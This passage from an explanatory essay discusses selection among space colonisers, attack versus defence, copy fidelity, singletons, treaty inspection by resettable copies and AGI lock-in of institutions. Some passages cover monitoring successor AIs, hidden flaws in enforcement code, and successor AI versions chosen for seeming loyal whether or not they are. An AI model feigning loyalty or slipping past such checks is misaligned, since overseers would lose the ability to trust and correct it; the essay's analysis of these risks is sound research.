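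These numbers are guesses, and a larger slowdown would matter more. A slowdown of one millionth would put the patient coloniser 10,000 years behind over the same distance. If both sides had launched from the same place at the same time, that delay might lose it many of the farthest galaxies.

Selection for speed has a limited time in which to work, because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. Sandberg puts the limit at about 15 billion light years, measured in today's distances. If empty space went on forever, any speed penalty would be decisive, because the faster kind would eventually surround the slower. The limit also removes an objection to growing first and enjoying later, that "later" might never come. In Shulman's scenario, it comes when no unclaimed galaxy is left within reach.

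Stopping for pleasure along the way would slow the colonisers much more. With landings 100 light years apart, as in the best row of the table, one year of leisure at every stop adds up to ten million years over a billion light years. A patient lineage would have to postpone its enjoyment for ten million generations. Hanson accepted Shulman's point provided the colonisers had this patience, which he said would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

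Longer flights would reduce the number of generations. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to other galaxies, and points out that with so few generations there is much less room for selection than in Hanson's model. Over such distances it can also pay to wait for better technology. A probe with a head start of $d$ years loses its lead if

$$d < L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right),$$

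where $L$ is the distance, $v_1$ is its speed and $v_2$ is the speed of the later probe. Near light speed, going a billionth faster makes up for a year's delay over a billion light years. A coloniser could spend a thousand years on its own affairs before leaving and still draw level over that distance if its probes were a millionth faster.

### Would the racers burn everything?

Even patient colonisers might use up most of the resources they hoped to enjoy, by dismantling whole solar systems for fuel to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. Shulman expects this to become less worthwhile as space fills up and fewer places are left to claim, and he sees no reason to burn the last solar systems for fuel.

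Sandberg finds that launching probes at high speed would use little of the available energy. One solar system could power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy at 87% of light speed. By his scaling, launching them fast enough for the faint radiation filling space to start slowing them would take the energy of about 100 million solar systems, still a tiny fraction of the $10^{22}$ stars he counts in the reachable universe. Probes made of ordinary matter would have a lower top speed, because radiation and heat would damage them.

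At that limit, colonisers can still spend more by sending more probes, each of which gives them another chance to win. A simple contest shows how much of their resources this could consume. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of equal size, which they divide in proportion to what each has spent. If one spends half of its property, the other does best by doing the same. Together they spend half a galaxy to reach an even split, which they could have agreed on without spending anything. If ten players each owned a tenth of the first galaxy, each would spend 90% of its share.

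How much colonisers waste therefore depends on whether extra probes keep improving the odds of arriving first and on how many separate parties are competing. Colonies with the same aims would not care which of them won a galaxy, so they could avoid this waste even if each managed its own resources.

Pooling resources also helps at the start. When two groups leave the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one can aim at all the same targets and fly faster. Sandberg concludes that it wins every target unless the other group surprises it or both have reached the speed limit. A poorer group can sometimes overtake by settling nearby systems first and using their energy for a faster launch. In one of his examples, this cuts the time a group needs to reach a star 200 light years away from 361 years to 214, ahead of a better-equipped rival that takes 240, though the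 rival could copy the plan. Small groups that expected such a race would have a strong reason to merge before it began, even if distance later divided them.

### Can settlers keep what they reach?

If defence is much easier than attack, whoever reaches a star first can hold it using a small part of its resources. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that the first division of star systems could then last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trade. Allocating stars by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest. Selection would be strong during the race to settle but weak afterwards, because fast-growing colonies could not take territory from slow-growing neighbours.

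Space may favour defenders, because an attacker must accelerate its weapons across light years and slow them down again, while the defender can use the resources of a whole star. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources to keep them from an invader, so an attacker that wanted those resources would lose by attacking. This would not deter an attacker that only wanted to destroy its rival.

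One reply to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence wins in space at about 80%. On that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value, assuming that nearly all the value survives if defence wins and almost none does otherwise. The 80% is one commenter's intuition, and the same person raised the serious difficulty that the most efficient structures in space may be huge and unable to dodge attacks, so defenders would have to build something less productive to be safe.

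History also gives some reason to doubt that defenders would keep their advantage. Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way past them. It suggests that the advantage could last longer once there was no new technology left to discover, but nobody knows whether the final technology would favour attackers or defenders.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that attackers would have the advantage over defenders. Its author imagines self-replicating probes that study a system's defences and redesign themselves to beat them, and doubts that any defence could hold. Another danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would spread at light speed and destroy everything it reached. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger it, and the author puts the chance that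 it is a real danger at 50%. The author also acknowledges that only a minority of the people they consulted think attackers would have the advantage.

Having more independent systems makes such a disaster more likely. If 100 million of them each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of setting one off, the chance that at least one would do so within 10,000 years would be 63%. This calculation assumes that the disaster is physically possible, that the yearly risk never falls and that the systems are truly independent. Exact copies might not be independent. If the original would never trigger vacuum decay, neither would a hundred million faithful copies, but a flaw that led one copy to trigger it could be present in all of them.

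If attackers can seize systems with little effort, the most aggressive lineages gain resources and selection continues at full strength. If they can only destroy systems, nobody gains anything that could help their lineage grow, and vacuum decay would end the competition. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate excluded vacuum decay from it for this reason, so the estimate of 20% lost does not cover every way the future could go wrong.

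In the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Torres drew on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture of universal conflict largely flawed, and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future. Much of the dispute depends on how many resources an attack would take compared with a defence, and nobody can yet estimate either at the limits of technology.

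Safe borders would not stop selection completely. Members of a colony could still multiply at one another's expense. Colonies might also fail from within, and neighbours could then resettle the empty systems. Lineages that were good at lasting would gradually replace the rest, even without war.

### Copies out of contact

Hanson's frontier depends on colonists' values varying, and exact copying could remove much of that variation. A probe could carry several copies of its instructions and correct errors by majority vote. With three copies, if each copy of a digit had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks, at least two would be wrong about three times in a trillion. Bostrom suggests going further and encrypting a replicator's controls, so that a random change would almost certainly stop it working. A broken probe leaves no descendants, so such errors could not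 accumulate.

But colonies must also learn, and error correction cannot separate useful lessons from the start of a change in values. Bostrom thinks growth, new abilities and new combinations of mental modules could all have unpredicted effects. He proposes safety pacts, in which a mind about to change itself appoints a copy to judge the result and reverse it if necessary. Forethought describes a similar check for institutions. Each colony could store the original AI that knew the founders' aims, and restart it from time to time to examine its successors. This check would not need messages from home. It might still fail if the original could not understand its successors, or if those who controlled the restart had already changed and chose not to run it.

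If these methods worked, there would be little variation within a lineage for selection to act on. Selection would still act between lineages that began with different values, so the mix of values at launch would matter much more than later mutation. Hanson's race for speed could still happen, but mostly among the lineages that existed at the start.

Colonies that share values still can't respond jointly to events if they are too far apart. Two identical colonies a thousand light years apart can follow the same standing orders, such as leaving certain stars alone and never attacking each other. Each can also work out roughly what the other would do in a given situation, since they began as the same mind. But if raiders arrived at one colony, the other would learn of it a thousand years later, and any help would take at least another thousand years to arrive. The two could also send probes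 to the same star, each unaware that the other had done so.

A dispersed lineage of copies might hold millions of stars, while the largest collective able to act as one remained no bigger than a star system or a small cluster of them. Dandelions are a rough comparison. Many of them set seed without fertilisation, so one plant's descendants can be nearly identical and scattered across a continent, but they do not act together. Where two such lineages of copies met, the colonies on the border would have to rely on nearby resources to fight or bargain. A lineage that owned half a galaxy could then lose a border system to a much smaller neighbour, because most of its strength was too far away to help.

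## Could anything stop or steer this selection?

Once colonists are light years apart, nobody can impose new rules on all of them, so any rules for controlling selection would have to be in place before they leave. Bostrom suggests that a world authority could hold back large-scale settlement until it knew how to give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. But someone would first have to control selection at home.

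People have not managed to stop or steer this kind of selection before. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) gives the example of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi calls a future an "evolutionary future" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

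### Preventing the wrong variants

Bostrom sees two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, the conscious agents who spend some of their resources on things they enjoy. One is to prevent agents that care only about growth from arising. The other is to change the conditions so that such agents no longer outcompete eudaemonic ones.

Bostrom thinks prevention fails even if copying is perfect, because minds would still change unpredictably as they learned and grew. Ruling out every dangerous change might require a completely static society that banned experiments, enhancement and social reform, which he considers undesirable in itself.

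Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would copy themselves without limit if they could, and would give up leisure to do it. If one in a billion minds are like this, and their lineages double every year relative to everyone else's, they will make up half the population after 30 years. Bostrom sees no way to remove such people beforehand that is both practical and ethical. He would use prevention only as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with aims hostile to human values.

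A population of copies of one well-tested mind would avoid the second problem, because it would contain no such people at the start. But somebody would have to exclude every other mind from copying, which raises the same ethical difficulty.

### Changing what selection rewards

Bostrom prefers the other option, which is to adjust the laws and customs that already help determine which agents prosper so that they favour the eudaemonic kind. A society could do this without eliminating the rest, since they are a threat only if they reduce what is available to eudaemonic agents. Robots that own property and feel nothing, for example, might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more, even with a smaller share.

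A ban on unwanted ways of life, such as outsourcing one's mental faculties, would sacrifice a lot of output. Bostrom proposes taxing them instead and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. In the earlier example, everyone earns 2% a year on their wealth, and eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of that income on enjoyment. Suppose a government taxes the other agents' income at 5% and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, who save it. If each group holds half the wealth, both groups' wealth now grows at 1.9% a year. This balance is stable because if the eudaemonic share falls below half, the tax raises more money for a smaller group, and the share recovers. A 1% tax would hold the eudaemonic share at a tenth of all wealth.

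Bostrom gives three reasons why enjoyment might need a subsidy, even though people who value it can pay for it themselves. Powerful growth-only agents might rob eudaemonic ones, openly or by influencing legislation. Some eudaemonic agents or their offspring might lose their taste for enjoyment, and too few agents might convert the other way to make up for it. The survival of eudaemonic agents is also a public good, which people can benefit from without paying. A gift of $100 towards it might be worth a tenth of a cent to each of a million people, or $1,000 in total, but the giver gets back only a tenth of a cent and so has little reason to give.

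The subsidy creates a new problem, because someone has to decide who qualifies. If it goes to agents who tell jokes and hold parties, selection will favour agents who do these things with the fewest resources, whether or not they enjoy them. A government that could not tell conscious minds from unconscious ones might end up subsidising a world of agents who hold parties but experience nothing.

### Why one country is not enough

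Suppose the country with the 5% tax has a neighbour of equal wealth where everyone cares only about growth. The first country grows at 1.9% a year and the second at 2%, so the first country's share of their combined wealth falls to 27% after 1,000 years and to less than 1% after 5,000. If economies doubled every month, with the same relative gap between growth rates, the fall to less than 1% would take about 12 years. The tax has stopped selection inside the country, but selection continues between the two countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

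Countries today keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He thinks such choices survive partly because technology changes too quickly for selection to spread the best practices at any one level of technology. If technological progress slowed, selection would have time to spread them. He also points out that people now live far above subsistence, which gives them room to make choices that bring no advantage.

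### Three conditions that might be enough

Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government ($W$), strong coordination among many powers ($C$) and a strong defensive advantage ($D$). He finds it hard to see how people could avoid one if all three were missing. On that assumption, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

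$$P(\text{no }W)\times P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }W)\times P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }W,\ \text{no }C).$$

This is only a lower bound because, for example, a world government might choose not to restrain competition. Assadi doesn't estimate the three probabilities. Someone who gave each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had failed, would have to accept a risk of at least 12.5%. To get the bound below 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance of at least 78%. (Assadi would reduce the risk to allow for the chance that humans go extinct or lose control to AI first.)

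Assadi cites the long trend towards larger political units in favour of a world government. He notes against it that no state has ever ruled the world, and that even one lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. Countries might create a world government gradually, since their elites already copy one another on matters such as the regulation of human cloning. But international bodies can rarely use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it cannot invade.

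Conquest is the other route. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles might let one power conquer the rest without such growth. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a 2026 Forethought note, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if AI then improved fast enough. But if several countries accelerated at about the same time, none would gain a decisive lead.

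Strong coordination without a government already exists on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Coordination between hostile powers is harder because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might use its gains to demand more the next year. Assadi discusses two remedies. Each country could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the treaty, or the two could jointly build robots to enforce it.

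Jointly built machines are only as trustworthy as their code. In 2015, the organisers of a programming contest asked for software that would appear to check nuclear warheads honestly but would secretly approve fakes. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material. Partly for such reasons, Assadi is not convinced that AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. If they resemble today's neural networks, their workings may be as hard for them to read as human brains are for people. He thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

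He also considers whether powers will have less to fight about. People usually value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so wealthy countries may see less point in risking a war. But this is a fact about present-day humans, and selection might favour agents who want resources without limit.

Assadi's historical example of a strong defensive advantage is the Andaman Islanders, who could remain hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. He thinks it is unclear whether defence will ultimately be easier than attack, on Earth or in space. Even if defence is easier, people might first have to give up present enjoyment to secure territory, and he is unsure they would.

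Assadi's second condition contradicts Bostrom less than it seems to. Bostrom counts a stable alliance as a singleton, and even a universal moral code that people enforce on one another. Coordination strong enough to control selection permanently would probably count as one too. Defensive advantage is an exception because it could protect many independent powers with no authority above them, although each would still have to control selection among its own members.

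### Inspectors who forget

Shulman describes a way to use copying to enforce treaties. Two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different lineage, might both want to ban a dangerous technology, but each would fear that the other's inspectors were also spies.

1. The states form inspection teams that contain copies from both lineages.
2. Each team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering and whose code anyone can read.
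3. All members see the same sensor feeds, and each has a separate way to raise the alarm.
4. The team can send only short, public messages, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
5. The states regularly return each team to a saved state, which erases what it has seen.

If a team can report only "clear" or "violation" once a day, a member would need about 22,000 years to smuggle out a one-megabyte weapon design through those reports, even if the team had no resets. A single report can still reveal something valuable, such as whether a secret factory exists, but the treaty may be intended to reveal exactly that.

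Forgetting also has a drawback. A team that starts each inspection from the same saved state cannot learn from experience, so a trick that fools it once will probably fool it again. The states would have to update the team occasionally, and each update would give them another chance to tamper with it. The program that houses the team could also contain hidden flaws of the kind that won the 2015 contest.

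Inspection could use a lot of computing. Shulman suggests there might be as many monitors as other residents. If each monitor used as much computing as each other resident, monitoring would take half the total, and a state that avoided it would have twice as much left for everything else. The treaty therefore has to cover every serious rival.

Shulman expects that adding more lineages to such teams could eventually produce a singleton. Societies of independent minds could use the method too, since each would need only a few trusted minds to copy. Superorganisms would find it easier to agree to the treaty and keep it, because their members would not disagree about whether it was worthwhile.

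Even a successful treaty might come too late to save what people now value, because competition could already have changed the minds that sign it. Shulman therefore suggests shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, before competition has had much time to change them.

### How an institution could last

A singleton would also have to last. Human governments change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove this source of change and let institutions pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. According to Forethought, the paper calls a feature of the world locked in at some moment if its long-run form was very uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing within a narrower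 range.

The founders would train an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it. They would then put the AGI in charge of the police and army, or build every police and military machine to obey the constitution. Copies in many places would protect the AGI from accidents, and the stored original could examine its successors, for example in a space colony.

Such storage lasts far longer if lost sites are replaced. Suppose that ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of destruction every year. If nobody replaces lost sites, the chance that any of them lasts 1,000 years is about 0.04%. If the surviving sites replace every loss within a year, the files disappear only if all ten fail in the same year, which has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of happening in any given year. Much greater dangers would then be a single event that destroyed all ten sites at once, or a government decision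 to stop replacing them.

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. Forethought imagines a world government that can keep power for ten years, uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. Ten such stages would take it past 10,000 years. But if each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the regime has only a 35% chance of getting through all ten, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has an 81% chance of never failing. Lock-in therefore requires a regime's yearly risk of failure to drop faster than its time in power grows.

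Forethought expects new threats to become rarer as technology approaches its limits and AI gets better at predicting disasters. It does not treat lock-in as certain. It estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century.

### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton has no rivals, but its members still differ and can gain at one another's expense. With only one group, the between-group part of the two-level Price equation is zero, leaving only selection within the group, which favours defectors. Companies and states with too many defectors can lose to better-run rivals, whereas a singleton has to deal with defectors entirely through its own rules.

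Its agencies could compete for budgets. If one agency started with 5% of the total budget and its funding grew 1% a year faster than the others', it would have more than half after 300 years, even if it did nothing useful with the money. Factions could compete for posts and fill them with their own supporters or copies. Successive versions of the governing AI would also be under selection. If each version chose its successor from several candidates, the candidate that appeared most loyal would win, whether or not it was loyal.

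Bostrom recognises that a singleton would have to regulate its own population. He suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, perhaps with a ban on the most dangerous types. A government made up of copies could go further by resetting officials to a saved state before they formed private loyalties, and by giving them no say in which of them it copied. These measures would leave little room for selection, but they would again limit learning.

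A singleton with no offspring would have to keep control indefinitely, whereas an animal's body has to control its cells only until it has reproduced. Assadi mentions Hanson's related worry that a world government might "rot" with age, as organisms, firms, legal systems and software seem to. Younger rivals normally replace a decaying firm, but a singleton would have no outside rivals to replace it.

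A singleton therefore shifts selection to its own members and can choose which traits to reward, as a breeder does with a herd. But it could judge those traits badly, and the officials who did the judging would be under selection too.

### What could go permanently wrong

A tyrant could use the same tools. Shulman warns that copies from one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, and could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state would be especially stable because its rulers would have no outside society to show them a better way of life. They could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might prefer to, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than working out which changes threaten the regime.

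Forethought imagines a Stalin who could copy himself and put a copy in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army and police. Such a regime would not have ended with his death. A later dictator might not need terror, because the regime could design its citizens to approve of it. Forethought also suspects that people who would seize global power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

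Well-meaning founders could also do permanent damage. If a Roman emperor had been able to lock in the values of his time, acceptance of slavery would have been among them. Moral views may improve partly because young people grow up to disagree with their elders. A society that designed every new mind to share its morality could lose this source of change without noticing, because nobody would be left to point out the mistake.

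### The case for keeping many powers

Bostrom lists several ways a divided world limits the harm one bad state can do. Its people may emigrate, other states may intervene or overtake it, and the example of more successful neighbours may lead to reform or revolution. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. A good singleton could keep some of the benefit of division by maintaining varied societies inside its borders, but its central government could ignore or end any of their experiments whose results it didn't like.

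These safeguards work best if badly governed states are also weaker, which may stop being true once states no longer depend on people's work. Competition would then no longer help remove a tyranny. The growth-only neighbour in the tax example gains from having nothing that people value. Keeping many powers therefore protects better against stagnation and error than against the loss of values that make a state less competitive.

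Assadi is cautious about trying to stop an evolutionary future. If competition shapes history so strongly that leaders' choices hardly matter, an attempt to stop that future will probably fail. A push for world government could also lead to the tyranny Caplan describes, so Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising.

One compromise would be a treaty that left most matters to separate powers and controlled only the most dangerous kinds of competition, such as unlimited copying or an arms race. It could expire at fixed intervals unless its members renewed it. They could correct its mistakes at each renewal, but the agreement could also collapse. If the treaty came up for renewal every century, with a 5% chance of collapse each time, it would have about a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Renewing it every thousand years would raise that to about 60%,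 but a mistake in its terms could then last a thousand years.
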